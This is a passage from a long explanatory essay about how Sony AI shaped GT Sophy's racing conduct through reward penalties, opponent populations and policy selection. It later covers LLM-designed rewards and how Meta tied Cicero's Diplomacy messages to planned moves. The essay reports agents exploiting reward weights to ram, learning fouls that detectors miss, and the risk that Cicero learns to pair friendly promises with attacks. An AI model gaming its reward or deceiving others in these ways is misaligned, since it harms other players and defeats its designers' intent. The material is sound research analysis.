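The same numbers show how a large penalty makes an agent timid. If a successful pass earns 29.2 units and a collision loses 129, a pass is worth attempting as long as the risk of a collision is below about 18%. With an additional penalty of 1,000 for any collision, the limit falls to 2.5%. The risk in close racing is probably seldom that low. Pulling over also starts to make sense, because five seconds at the roadside reduces progress by only about 196 units.

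These sums depend heavily on the weights. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) trained a later agent that drives in Gran Turismo 7 using camera images and the car's own sensors. They gave progress a weight of 1, overtaking 3, the penalty for squared speed difference 0.5, and the fixed penalty for contact 6. With these weights, pushing in the example without a clean pass would earn about 58 units before penalties. The penalties would total 8 at 2 m/s and 56 at 10 m/s, so even the hard push would bring a small net gain.

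The example assumes that the agent loses no speed in the impact and has no other way past. Both will rarely be true at once, so the example doesn't show that the agent routinely rams other cars. But when both are true, these penalties would not be enough to stop it from ramming.

Choosing such weights by hand is difficult even for specialists. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game. The participants saw 15 pairs of video clips and which landing in each pair an expert preferred. Six of them also received a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert. Agents trained on those six participants' final weights landed on the target pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

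The groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Participants changed their weights often, 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. They could make so many changes in one sitting because nobody trained an agent between them. GT Sophy's developers had to train an agent for a week or more and watch it race to learn how a set of weights affected its conduct.

### Why a small penalty no longer made the agent timid

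The final reward again penalises every collision, as the first version did, but the agent did not become as timid as before. Sony AI says this is because the agent had better opponents to train against and had become better at driving near other cars.

Some of that improvement came from larger neural networks, a better learning algorithm and more varied training situations, and some came from changes in how the agent received information about other cars. An agent that can't tell where a rival is going has to keep a large distance to avoid the penalty, so poor information can make it look timid.

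Sony AI first tried a system similar to lidar, the laser ranging used on many self-driving cars. The game projected up to two dozen imaginary rays from the agent's car and returned the distance at which each one hit an opponent. The system could miss a car between two rays or behind another car, and the distances did not directly show whether an opponent was slowing down.

The next system divided the area around the agent into cells. Each cell held the speed, steering angle and relative position of the nearest car inside it, so the agent could not see a second car in the same cell. The agent's behaviour could also change abruptly when a car crossed from one cell into the next. More training might have smoothed this out, but only for the kinds of driving the agent met in training, and the human drivers might have driven differently.

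The developers settled on two lists, one of the cars ahead and one of the cars behind, each ordered from nearest to farthest. The lists covered 60 metres ahead (75 at Sarthe) and 20 metres behind, and had room for all seven opponents. A car's place in a list changed much less often than its grid cell had.

Sony AI illustrates the result with a moment from the October 2021 event, when GT Sophy was side by side with an opponent on a straight. In training, the agent learns to estimate how much future reward each combination of steering and throttle will bring. When GT Sophy was moved closer to the opponent in this scene, driving straight on remained its best option, but the estimate for steering into the other car dropped sharply. At least in this scene, the agent had learned to avoid causing a collision without learning to keep away from the opponent.

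The penalties didn't prevent every bad decision. In the *Peer Review File*, Wurman and colleagues mention that the agent sometimes tried to pass in the final chicane at Sarthe and got a penalty, although they had tried hard to discourage this and it could have passed later in the race. J. Christian Gerdes, one of the referees, had suggested that the reward's time horizon was too short for the agent to learn patience. Experienced drivers often follow a car for a while and prepare a pass over several corners. The agent's future rewards were discounted with a half-life of 6.6 seconds, so a place gained now counted for about twice as much as the same place gained one or two corners later.

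### Racing without the penalties

Wurman and colleagues tested the penalties with an ablation, training agents with the October 2021 setup but removing penalties from the reward. One version had no any-collision penalty, and another had no collision penalties at all. Teams of four raced at Sarthe against four copies of the October agent. For each team, the researchers averaged ten seven-lap races and compared its score with its number of "questionable collisions". The eight finishing places are worth 39 points in total, so a team that scores 19.5 has tied.

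The agent became notably more aggressive when penalties were removed from its reward, and the test drivers and stewards judged both altered versions much too unsportsmanlike. The version without the any-collision penalty was still penalized for rear-end and unsporting collisions, so its reward resembled the blame-based ones from before July 2021, and it had the same problem. This is good evidence that the small penalty for any contact was necessary, and that badly written fault rules were not the only cause of the earlier trouble.

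The effect appears to be large. The researchers' chart for this experiment goes up to 120 questionable collisions, while a similar chart comparing different training opponents goes up to 50.

The experiment doesn't show what each of the other penalties contributed, because no version left out just the rear-end penalty or just the unsporting one. It also didn't test an agent with only a larger any-collision penalty, so the claim that such an agent would be too timid rests on the developers' account of their earlier attempts.

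Wurman and colleagues describe the count of questionable collisions as a rough indication of possible penalties. The count is good enough to separate versions of the agent that behave very differently, especially alongside the team score, since an agent that avoided collisions by pulling over for everyone would lose badly. It cannot show whether a steward would have penalised a particular collision or how much harm the collision did, and it presumably misses blocking without contact.

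If the count recognises suspicious collisions in much the same way as the reward does, an agent may have learned a kind of foul that neither detects. The judgement of the stewards and test drivers therefore matters, since they could object to anything they saw, but it was not precise either. Wurman and colleagues told the referees that they had run a few tests with very good drivers from Polyphony Digital, and that the criteria remained subjective.

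The opponents in these races were all copies of the October agent, so a low count is weak evidence about how an agent would treat a human who brakes early or misses a corner.

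## Training opponents, choosing the final driver and judging its conduct

An agent's reward determines how much a collision counts against it, but the agent learns how likely a collision is from the cars it trains against. In the earlier worked example, a pass was worth attempting while the risk of a collision stayed below about 18%. With the same reward function, an agent will learn to hang back if its training opponents hit it on three passes out of ten, and to pass whenever it can if they hold their lines and almost never hit it. Either policy suits the cars the agent trained against, but it can be wrong for different ones.

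### Three populations of opponents

Wurman and colleagues tested how much this matters by training agents against three populations of opponents. One group raced only the game's built-in drivers, which are relatively slow. Another raced previously trained agents that were prone to causing accidents. The baseline group raced the same opponents as the October 2021 agent, a mixture of built-in drivers and earlier agents that were relatively well behaved.

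The researchers trained five agents from scratch for each population. They then raced these agents against the October agent and measured team scores and questionable collisions, as in the experiment on collision penalties. The paper gives the results only as points on a chart, but Sony AI describes the chart in words.

The agents that trained with built-in drivers had middling scores and caused many collisions. Their opponents had behaved too much alike, so the agents never learned to deal with any other kind of driver. The agents that trained with aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually ends in a crash, so they kept away from other cars and weren't very competitive. Sony AI calls this a kind of "learned helplessness", though keeping away was a sensible policy in their training races.

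The baseline agents did best on both measures, so the agents that learned avoidance from aggressive opponents didn't even have a better collision record.

A very large collision penalty and overly rough training opponents both make an agent keep away from other cars, so a developer can't tell from a timid agent's driving which one is the cause. The two problems need different remedies. If the agent has learned to expect crashes, cutting the penalty might make it bolder, but would also give it less reason to avoid causing crashes itself.

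The test favoured the baseline agents somewhat. They raced against copies of the October agent, which had trained with the same mixture of opponents and presumably drove much like the better-behaved cars in it. Agents trained against aggressive drivers might have compared better in a rougher race. The experiment is good evidence that training opponents affect an agent's conduct, but weaker evidence that this mixture was the right one for racing against people.

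Opponents can also make an agent timid by being too slow. On the last lap at Sarthe in July 2021, one of the agents passed the human driver Tomoaki Yamanaka, who then retook the place on the final straight. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) reports that the agent had braked and let him through. Its training opponents could not catch up once they fell behind, so it had little experience of a car trying to pass. For the October race, the developers trained successively better opponents and made sure they were well behaved.

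### Staging rare encounters

Even with good opponents, some situations seldom arise by chance, which Wurman and colleagues call the exposure problem. Their example is the slingshot pass, in which a driver follows closely in another car's slipstream, where air resistance is lower, and uses the extra speed to pass. The move needs a long straight and an opponent in the right place. These conditions may occur together a few times in a race or not at all. If that opponent always drives on the right, the agent will learn to pass only on the left, and a human can block the pass by driving on the left.

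The developers responded with mixed-scenario training. A retired Gran Turismo competitor helped them identify a few situations on each track that were likely to decide a race, and they started many training runs in those situations, with random variations. At Sarthe these were the eight-car start, the slipstream pass and the final chicane in light traffic. In some slipstream runs, a simple controller kept the opponent on a chosen path, such as the left side of the road. More general runs lasted 150 seconds and put zero, one, two, three or seven opponents near the agent.

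Training for Sarthe also included what the paper calls mistake learning. When the agent lost control during an evaluation race, the system recorded the situation from shortly before that moment and used it as a starting point for more training.

Staging matters for conduct because a collision penalty only affects what an agent learns about collisions it has had or nearly had. Drivers need etiquette most in the crowded first corner or when two cars enter a chicane side by side. If the agent rarely meets these situations in training, the penalties have little influence on how it drives in them.

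The agent could also forget skills, because it learned from random samples of stored experience. If a sample happened to contain few race starts, the agent's starts could get worse. The developers therefore divided the store into eight to ten tables, one for each skill or group of situations, and drew a fixed share of every sample from each. Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022) reports that this made performance far more consistent. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) still uses the technique for Gran Turismo.

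Wurman and colleagues measured how these methods affected the agent's score. Against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, agents with the full setup averaged 19.73 points. Agents trained without some part of the slipstream training, or without the passing bonus, averaged between 14.88 and 19.41. The experiment counted points but not collisions, so it shows that staging made the agent more competitive, but not whether it made the agent more polite.

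Giving the agent sorted lists of nearby opponents had already helped it drive close to them, but in July it still slowed down when a car was 40 to 80 metres ahead, too far away to be a danger. The developers found that it was relying on an input that indicated only whether any car was within 75 metres in front. They removed that input, so the agent had to use the other car's distance and speed, and added training runs in which it had to catch a car 30 to 70 metres ahead.

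The earlier agent still saw every other car as a single point, while a human can see the whole vehicle. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) credits the later camera-based agent's better results on one track to seeing which way an opponent was facing.

GT Sophy also perceived cars behind it as clearly as those in front, whereas human players have to use mirrors or turn the view. Wurman and colleagues point out that the agent never practised against opponents with blind spots, so it didn't intentionally take advantage of those blind spots. For the same reason, it presumably never learned to leave extra room for a driver who might not have seen it.

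### From thousands of policies to one

The agent's skills kept fluctuating after its overall performance levelled off, so a later policy might be slightly better at the slipstream pass but slightly worse in the chicane. The developers saved policies at regular intervals, thousands in all, and chose the final driver from them in five steps.

1. Each saved policy ran one race against other agents. The developers kept those on the Pareto frontier for lap time, collisions and leaving the course, which means that no other policy matched them on every measure and beat them on at least one.
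2. The remaining policies went through an "n-athlon", a set of tests for overall racing and for particular skills such as starting and using the slipstream. The developers combined the results in a ranked spreadsheet.
3. A committee of researchers studied the rankings, plots and videos, and picked a small set that seemed the most competitive and the best behaved.
4. Every pair of these policies met in a series of four-against-four races, scored like the coming event. The committee looked at team scores and collisions again.
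5. The best candidates raced against test drivers at Polyphony Digital, whose subjective reports counted in the final decision.

The first filter can't ensure good conduct. The fastest policy stays on the Pareto frontier however many collisions it has, because no other policy beats its lap time. The filter also uses only one race per policy, so many of the thousands of policies will look clean by luck. A policy that has a collision in half its races has an even chance of a clean record after one race, but only about a one in a thousand chance after ten independent races. The repeated races in the later rounds therefore make a lucky pass much less likely.

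The committee had to decide how much speed to give up for cleaner driving, and the test drivers could find faults that nobody had thought to measure. For example, some agents timidly moved aside when a human-driven car lunged at them from a safe distance. Other agents had never lunged at them this way in races, so none of the automatic tests had revealed the fault.

After July the developers added a test for needless slowing behind a distant car and another that recreated Yamanaka's pass. These tests let them discard policies that repeated a known mistake, but wouldn't necessarily reveal a new one. That is why Peter Wurman, who led the project, says in Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer* that races between agents don't show whether an agent is ready for the variety of human driving styles.

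### A gentler policy for the start

The start at Sarthe was especially hard because all eight cars accelerated from a standstill and soon reached the first chicane together. Eight copies of GT Sophy might get through fairly smoothly, but starts with human drivers were always chaotic and involved a fair amount of bumping. The developers tried many versions of the reward to find a policy that started in a way the test drivers would accept without losing too many places.

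In July the agents had one policy for driving alone and another for traffic. One of them switched policies in the middle of a corner, at a speed and position that the traffic policy couldn't handle, and spun off. For October the developers trained a single larger network to do both jobs. They made a deliberate exception at Sarthe, where they switched after the first 2,100 metres to a slightly more competitive policy for the rest of the race.

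Despite the gentler starting policy, the agent that started first collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the course and dropped to last place, though it recovered to win. Immediately afterwards, the same drivers ran a friendly rematch in which the agents used the starting policy for the whole race, and the results were similar. Perhaps driving more gently barely hurt the agents' results, at least when they were so much faster than the humans, but this was only one extra race.

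### The two events

Each event had three races, with four copies of GT Sophy against the same four Japanese drivers: Yamanaka, Takuma Miyazono, Ryota Kokubun and Shotaro Ryu. First to eighth place earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and points counted double at Sarthe.

| | July 2021 | October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Seaside and Maggiore, agents–humans | 40–38 | 54–24 |
| Sarthe, agents–humans | 30–48 | 50–28 |
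| Total, agents–humans | 70–86 | 104–52 |
| Agents' collision penalties | Two, plus one warning | Two at Sarthe |
| Humans' collision penalties | One | One at Sarthe, plus two warnings |

The July points split follows from the finishing order at Sarthe, where the humans came first, second, fifth and seventh. The agents had been two points ahead before that race. The July penalties cover the whole event, while the October penalties cover only Sarthe, which had the most incidents. Both sides also received several smaller penalties there for leaving the course.

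The agents' victory in October seems to have owed more to speed and steadiness in traffic than to a cleaner record. They had as many collision penalties at Sarthe alone in October as in all three July races, although *Sony's racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)* says that learning to avoid penalties made all the difference. Sony AI's analysis of the July defeat focuses on the spin, the slow driving behind distant cars and the place given up to Yamanaka. Michael Spranger, then Sony AI's chief operating officer, told Digital Trends that the agents lost in July because they were too timid.

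Miyazono did notice a change in the agents' manners, however. In July the humans had to hold back in corners so that the agents didn't push them off the track. He told MIT Technology Review that in October an agent alongside him in a corner left "just enough space for your car to go through". Both accounts can be true, because drivers also notice having to give way in corners where nothing serious enough for a penalty happens.

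### What a few races can establish

The agents have four recorded collision penalties over both events and the humans have two, which is too few to show which side drove more fairly. If each penalty had been equally likely to go to either side, the agents would still have received at least four of the six about a third of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval for the agents' penalty rate runs from less than a third of the humans' rate to about 22 times it. Even this wide interval assumes that the penalties were independent and treats the July and October agents as one driver.

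A low collision count doesn't prove good manners either, because the other drivers may be the ones avoiding contact. In July, the human drivers held back to avoid being run off the road, so the agents had fewer collisions than their driving would otherwise have caused.

The choice of opponents further limits the conclusions. All four humans were among the best players in the world, and by October they had already raced against GT Sophy. They were in some ways more predictable than weaker players, and they could adapt to the agents. Half the field were also copies of the agent. Two copies raced within inches of each other at Seaside without incident, which is impressive driving but little evidence of what happens when the other driver makes a mistake.

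Engadget's *Sony's Sophy racing AI beats Gran Turismo's top talent* describes another exhibition, a three-lap race at Maggiore that one agent won by more than five seconds. Another of the four agents misjudged a pass and drove head-on into a wall. A convincing test of the agents' conduct would need many races against drivers of different abilities, with stewards who didn't know which cars the agents were driving.

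The races show that the July agents were fit to take part in an event from which their predecessors would have been disqualified, and that in October the agents beat excellent drivers by a wide margin without a large excess of penalties. Wurman's description of GT Sophy as the first real AI "that we could call a good sport", quoted in Sony AI's 2026 retrospective, goes further than that evidence.

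Outside experts mostly commented on the agent's skill. J. Christian Gerdes, the Stanford engineer who refereed the paper, spent a long time watching the agent to see whether it was doing more than repeating a fast lap. In Michigan Public's *A.I. has mastered 'Gran Turismo'* (2022), he says that it made manoeuvres that would take a human driver a career to master. In Scientific American's *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo* (2022), he stresses how hard it is to drive fast while interacting smoothly with unpredictable people. Both remarks support the claim that the agent raced intelligently, but neither is a verdict on its fairness.

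### The reward and the people who chose

Elia Kaufmann, a robotics researcher at the University of Zurich, objected more directly in MIT Technology Review, pointing out that human researchers still chose which of the agent's learned behaviours to keep, and so judged what counted as good etiquette. Kaufmann did not work on GT Sophy, although he had written earlier Gran Turismo papers with Sony researchers.

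The final selection was probably not the main source of the agent's manners, though he is right about the process. In the experiment with three populations, the baseline agents were the last policies from their training runs, with no selection by hand, and they still had the best collision record of the three groups. Selection also can't produce behaviour that none of the candidates has. When test drivers rejected the agents just before the July event, the developers changed the reward and trained new ones.

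People had much more influence earlier. They set the weights in the reward, decided which old agents were well behaved enough to serve as opponents, and picked the situations to stage. Before the October event, they tested the agent against top drivers every week or two and kept adjusting it. Many rounds of human judgement thus shaped the reward that produced good conduct, so it is hard to separate the effect of the reward from that of the judgement. Wurman and colleagues could have measured the effect of the final selection alone by racing selected and unselected policies against people, but they report no such comparison.

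Kaufmann thought it would be interesting to automate the judgement, and researchers have since tried to automate parts of it. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) looks for small sets of tests that identify the best policy, using 46 policies for Gran Turismo 7. In one version, a "sportsmanship rule" gives both agents a score of −1 if their cars collide. The rule is easy to compute but doesn't account for fault, so a policy can improve its score by keeping well away from reckless opponents. The agents trained with aggressive drivers had learned the same habit, and it made them poor racers.

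*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* used preferences from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, to choose between trained agents. This could replace the committee's hours of watching videos, but somebody would still have to check the model's preferences against those of stewards and drivers.

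## Adapting racing conduct to ordinary players and new instructions

Most people who play Gran Turismo 7 are less predictable than the four champions who raced GT Sophy in 2021. They brake in odd places, miss corners and may not know when they must leave another car room, so an agent that leaves just enough space for an expert may hit them. Good manners may also be different around beginners, who may turn in and crash during a late pass that an expert would see coming and make room for. After beating the champions, Sony AI described racing a broader range of players as its newest challenge and said it was refining the agent's etiquette to do so.

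### Four releases in Gran Turismo 7

The first public version appeared on 21 February 2023 in an event that ran until 29 March. Players could enter four races of increasing difficulty or race the agent one-on-one (Gran Turismo, *"Race Together," a Limited Time Event Is Now Available Until March 29*).

The clearest change in conduct was in how the agent used the edges of the track, where it had sometimes put two tyres on the grass during the exhibition races. This was legal, but Polyphony Digital wanted it to set a better example, so the developers encouraged it to stay between the lines, Wurman told Digital Trends. In the same interview, Spranger said that the agent would put pressure on players but wouldn't "divebomb" them, which means lunging up the inside so late that the other driver has to give way or crash. Wurman added that it would take advantage of a player's mistakes.

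Version 2.0 made the agent a permanent part of the game in November 2023, able to drive more than 340 cars on nine tracks. Sony AI describes how it taught the agent to handle so many cars, but mentions no change in its conduct toward other drivers. Version 2.1 followed in March 2025 and let players choose and tune the cars in their own races. Sony AI says it trained this version to show more sportsmanship, finesse and temperament, but does not define these terms. For version 3.0, part of a paid add-on in December 2025, PlayStation Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 Spec III & Power Pack DLC available December 4* promised "tail-to-nose battles". Close races are more exciting, but they leave beginners less room for mistakes.

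These are the companies' own descriptions. Sony AI's history of the project gives the numbers of cars and tracks for the releases, but no rates of contact, blocking or penalties. The game detects contact, so Sony could presumably compare collision rates for beginners and experts.

Outside reports are mixed and anecdotal. GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy Arrives in GT7 Update 1.29* (2023) describes a preview as more fun than any of its writer's earlier races against a computer, but that is little evidence about etiquette. O'Carroll, in *Game review*, lists version 3.0's "aggressive and vindictive" driving among its strengths. Nothing in the 2021 reward would teach an agent to take revenge, so "vindictive" may just describe how hard racing feels to the other driver. The praise also shows that some customers enjoy rough opponents.

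Others don't. In the comments on GTPlanet's *Surprise Gran Turismo 7 Update Brings Bugfixes and Power Pack Rebalancing*, one player complained that the agent still relied on "divebomb ramming" and a much more powerful car. The same player was pleased that one race no longer required cutting corners and ramming to win, which suggests they had been doing both. Another commenter recommended blocking "a lot" against a car with better grip, apparently describing their own tactics. A player in juanffy18's thread *Gran Turismo 7 “Power Pack” Paid DLC Now Available* enjoyed a race that stayed close until the last lap.

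None of these players called the agent too timid, but a handful of posts can't show how often it drives badly. The posts do suggest that some people treat the agent worse than they would a person. If so, an agent released to the public has to cope with deliberate fouls as well as mistakes.

### Writing a reward function from a sentence

If each new audience needs a different balance between boldness and care, tuning the reward by hand takes a lot of work. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* tests whether a language model can write the reward function from a text description instead. Sony AI's history gives the example of an instruction to drive fast, stay on the track and avoid collisions, but the main experiment used a vaguer instruction to create an agent that wins races, obeys standard motorsport rules and maintains "good sportsmanship".

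The search repeats five steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, receives the instruction and a description of the available data about the cars and track. It describes the parts of a reward function in English, then writes code for them and assigns their weights. It produces ten such functions.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with earlier judgements of agents.
3. The system trains one agent on each, for a fifth of the usual training time.
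4. GPT-4.1 compares every pair of agents, and a statistical model turns its ten choices into a ranking.
5. One of the researchers watches the best agent and comments on its driving. GPT-4o receives the comments, the agent's reward code and its training record, and revises the function.

After four rounds, the system uses the winning function to train an agent for a full-length run. The search alone uses as much training as four complete agents, so it reduces the attention needed from experts but not the amount of computing.

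The filter in step 2 gives each reward function a score of

(2P − n) / n,

where n is the number of earlier comparisons and P is the number in which the function gives the higher average reward to the agent that GPT-4.1 preferred. A function that agrees with eight comparisons out of ten scores 0.6, and one that agrees with half of them scores 0. The researchers found that this score predicted results reliably only after about 100 comparisons. Each search had collected at most 30 by the time it last used the filter, so the filter probably contributed little.

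In step 4, GPT-4.1 receives driving data and video from the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter. It describes matching 15-second clips of the two agents, and a language model reads all the descriptions and picks a winner. This comparison can't penalise a foul on the last lap because it covers only the start of the race.

To check these choices, the researchers asked ten people who knew the game to judge pairs of agents from video. The people agreed with one another 79% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74% of the time. Its agreement was 71% with driving data alone and 63% with video alone, so it relied mostly on the driving data. The people were judging speed and conduct together, so a model could often agree with them by recognising the faster agent, even if it judged fairness poorly.

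The finished agents started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. The researchers measured how long each agent spent touching other cars and how long it spent off the course. If either time exceeded the worst result among five GT Sophy agents, they counted the agent as finishing last.

| Version of the system | Runs within both limits | Runs that beat GT Sophy's average place |
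|---|---|---|
| Full search with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward function per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full search with automatic comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The best agent from the full search averaged 243 metres behind the leading car, compared with 318 for GT Sophy, which is impressive for a reward function that started from one sentence. But the conduct results seem to come more from the human comments than from the search. A gap between ten runs and eight could easily be chance, but one between ten and three rarely would be.

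The prompt for the automatic comments, however, told the language model to describe the agent's behaviour without saying whether it was good or bad, while the human was free to criticise. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model would do if it could criticise too.

The limits were also lenient in that the researchers ran 100 races per agent but kept only the middle half by performance. This makes the averages steadier, but it can discard the races with the worst crashes, which a steward would care about most.

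The researchers also adjusted the weights of the reward functions from two weaker runs to match the best function. The adjusted functions agreed with it almost perfectly across varied recorded driving, but one of the retrained agents gained places and had more collisions. This is likely because collisions make up little of the recorded driving, so two functions can agree nearly everywhere and still assign quite different rewards to a collision.

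### Planning on top of a finished policy

Another approach leaves the trained policy unchanged and corrects its actions during the race. In *Residual-MPPI*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to the original GT Sophy. Like Polyphony Digital, they wanted the agent to keep off the grass, but they had access only to its policy, not its reward function.

Their method infers what it needs from the policy's probabilities. GT Sophy's training algorithm belongs to a family that rewards an agent for keeping some randomness in its choices as well as for doing well. The ideal policy under such training satisfies

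log π(u | x) = Q(x, u) / α − log Z(x),

where π(u | x) is the probability of action u in situation x, Q is the total future reward expected after that action, and α is a constant that sets the value of randomness. Z depends on the situation but not on the action. In any one situation, then, more probable actions are those that lead to more reward, and a planner can use the log-probability in place of the missing reward function.

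Ten times a second, the planner predicts where GT Sophy's preferred actions would take the car over the next 1.5 seconds. It makes 500 randomly altered versions of that sequence, predicts the outcome of each, and scores them by

Σ_t γᵗ · [r_new(x_t, u_t) + ω′ · log π(u_t | x_t)],

with a small correction for the random changes. Here r_new is the reward for the new rule, ω′ sets how much the old policy's preferences count, and γ reduces the weight of later steps. The planner averages the best sequences, giving more weight to higher scores, then carries out only the first action and starts again.

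For the new rule, Wang and colleagues set r_new to −1,000,000 times the amount by which the car's squared distance from the centre of the track exceeds the squared limit. If the limit is 6 metres, exceeding it by one centimetre lowers the reward by about 120,000. With ω′ at 3, an action that is ten times as probable as another under GT Sophy's policy scores only about 7 higher. The penalty therefore outweighs GT Sophy's preferences whenever the planner predicts a breach, and the planner follows those preferences otherwise.

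| Driver | Lap time (seconds) | Steps off the course per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Original GT Sophy | 117.77 | 93.13 |
| Planner, without further adjustment | 123.34 | 9.03 |
| Planner, after about 100 more laps | 122.93 | 4.43 |
| Retrained correction, after 80,000 laps | 130.00 | 0.87 |

The last row is Residual-SAC, which trains a second network to correct GT Sophy's actions. It used 80,000 laps, about 38 times as many as the planner. The planner needs a model that predicts how the car will move, and Wang and colleagues trained theirs on about 2,000 laps before collecting another 100. Sony AI's ratio is 800 to one because it leaves out the 2,000 and counts "as few as 100" laps for the planner. The planner drove those 100 laps itself, although Sony AI's phrase "corrective data" might suggest human corrections.

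The saving is still large, especially since Residual-SAC couldn't complete a lap after 2,000 laps of training. However, the planner was about seven seconds faster, while the retrained agent broke the rule less often. Wang and colleagues reasonably call the retrained agent too conservative because it kept to the middle of the track, but a developer who cared only about compliance might prefer it.

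Without the log-probability term, the planner could not finish a lap. The researchers point out that a car can satisfy a rule about staying on course by standing still. An early version of GT Sophy similarly pulled over to avoid collisions. A conduct rule gives an agent no reason to race, so the planner also has to preserve the old policy's incentive to do so.

Staying on course involves one car and a fixed map, but a rule about collisions would also require a forecast of what other drivers will do. Wang and colleagues did not test such a rule. The planner also discounts future breaches steeply, so a breach 0.3 seconds further ahead counts for about half as much. The log-probability reflects later effects on GT Sophy's original reward, but not on compliance with the new rule. The car might therefore enter a corner in a position where it can no longer leave another driver room.

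### Racing from a camera image

Lee and colleagues kept a hand-designed reward and changed what the agent can perceive. Its camera image is only 64 pixels square and shows nothing behind the car. During training, a separate network that estimates future reward also receives the exact positions of nearby cars. The driving network never receives these positions, but it has a memory that helps it keep track of cars that have left the image.

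As published, the fixed penalty for contact and the penalty for squared speed difference both apply regardless of fault or which car was ahead, so the agent is penalized even when another car hits it from behind. GT Sophy's any-collision penalty worked the same way, but an agent without a rear view often can't see a car coming from behind.

The researchers also considered collisions when choosing which version to test. From each of three training runs, they took the saved policies that spent less time in contact than a human champion had in his worst trial, then chose the one with the largest winning margin. The agent then raced 19 built-in drivers, starting from last place. It won by a larger margin than GT Sophy and the human drivers in Tokyo, and matched GT Sophy at Spa.

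At Sarthe, the new agent beat most of the champion's results but spent more time in collisions than either he or GT Sophy did. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference from the champion mainly to randomness, because cars can end up in very different positions after the first corner, where most collisions occur. Randomness explains why races vary, but not why one driver does worse on average. They suggest more convincingly that GT Sophy avoided first-corner collisions because it knew exactly where the other cars were. The champion didn't have exact position data, but he drove only three trials per track and could restart a trial if he spun, so his record may look cleaner than it should.

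Starting an agent in last place also tests its manners mostly when it is trying to pass other cars. An agent that can't see behind it has a harder time behaving well when a faster car tries to pass, and that probably happened rarely in these races.

### What "avoid collisions" leaves out

An instruction to avoid collisions covers an important part of etiquette, and a program can easily check whether an agent follows it. But both the reward-design and the camera experiments measured contact by its duration. By that measure, a second of light rubbing is ten times as bad as a tenth-of-a-second hit that sends another car into a wall. Contact time also doesn't account for fault or count a dive-bomb that a beginner swerves to avoid, so an agent could look more polite in public races than against champions.

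A request for "good sportsmanship" covers everything a steward might object to, but the system turned it into roughly the same measurable parts that human designers had chosen. All 200 reward functions that the researchers analysed dealt with collisions, track limits and forward progress, and more than half also rewarded overtaking without contact. None of the ten most common kinds of reward concerned blocking or leaving room. The tests couldn't reveal what was missing because they measured only contact and time off the course.

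A more specific instruction would probably work better, such as "leave a car's width for anyone alongside you in a corner, and give back a place you gained by hitting somebody". The tests would have to match the instruction. Developers could stage encounters with a driver who brakes early, one who turns in without looking and one who runs wide and rejoins, then measure how much room the agent leaves. Beginners should be among the judges, because an expert may not notice that a gap is too small for someone who can't hold a steady line.

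## Tying Cicero's messages to its planned moves

Sony AI could penalise GT Sophy for collisions because the agent raced against other cars throughout its training. Meta could not penalise Cicero for lying in the same way, because Cicero learned how good each position was through self-play games in which its copies exchanged no messages. Simulating the conversations would have taken a huge amount of computation.

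Meta instead built the norm into how Cicero wrote its messages. A planner chose moves, and a language model wrote messages to match them. Most of the details come from the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022).

### From a plan to a message

The Cicero paper, by Bakhtin and colleagues, illustrates the process with a game in which Cicero plays Austria. Cicero has asked Italy to support its move from Vienna to Bohemia, and Italy wants support into Bulgaria in return. Cicero agrees and says it has ordered its unit in Serbia to support the move from Greece to Bulgaria.

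Meta's *CICERO* (2022), the blog post that announced the agent, divides the work behind such a reply into four steps:

1. Cicero predicts what every player will do, based on the board and its conversations.
2. A planning algorithm improves these predictions, and Cicero settles on moves for itself and for the player it is writing to.
3. A language model writes several candidate messages that fit the board, the conversation and those moves.
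4. Filters reject candidates that seem nonsensical, harmful to Cicero's position or inconsistent with the moves.

The moves from step 2 are called the intent. In this example, Austria's half of the intent has to include Serbia's support for the attack on Bulgaria, and Italy's half includes support for the attack on Bohemia.

Cicero's half of an intent is the one set of orders it currently plans to play. The partner's half is closer to a proposal. Cicero considers moves that the partner might plausibly make and that a human might plausibly bring up, then picks the one that is best for Cicero. The planner does give weight to moves that benefit the partner, as a reader (ClayStep) and the team's account (MetaAI_Official) discussed in an online question session. But when Cicero is playing Austria and recommends a move to Italy, it has chosen that move for Austria's benefit. Tying messages to a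 plan makes Cicero's statements about its own moves more accurate, but it doesn't make its advice impartial.

The intent also does not determine what the language model mentions. Bakhtin and colleagues show messages that Cicero wrote as England for three intents in the same position. In one, England planned to move an army to Norway and a fleet to the Barents Sea, a hostile move against Russia. Cicero told Germany about both moves but only asked Russia whether it would mind an army in Norway. When the intent was instead to move the army to Norway and help France into Belgium, Cicero wrote the same message to Russia, word for word.

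Intents contain only the orders of the two players in the conversation. The developers considered including other players' moves or a tone of voice, but richer intents would have been harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose. So when Cicero told Italy what Turkey was doing, or explained its own reasons, the intent didn't specify what it should say.

### Labelling human messages with intents

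The language model had 2.7 billion parameters and was pretrained on internet text. Meta trained it further on messages from 40,408 human games, which contained 12.9 million messages. To teach the model to write from an intent, Meta needed training data that paired each message with an intent, but human players don't record their plans.

The simplest way to label a message would be with the orders that the two players gave at the end of the turn, but those orders can contradict the message if the sender was lying or if a later message changed the sender's mind. Such labels would pair friendly promises with attacks, and a model that learned from them might write a friendly promise whenever it planned to attack.

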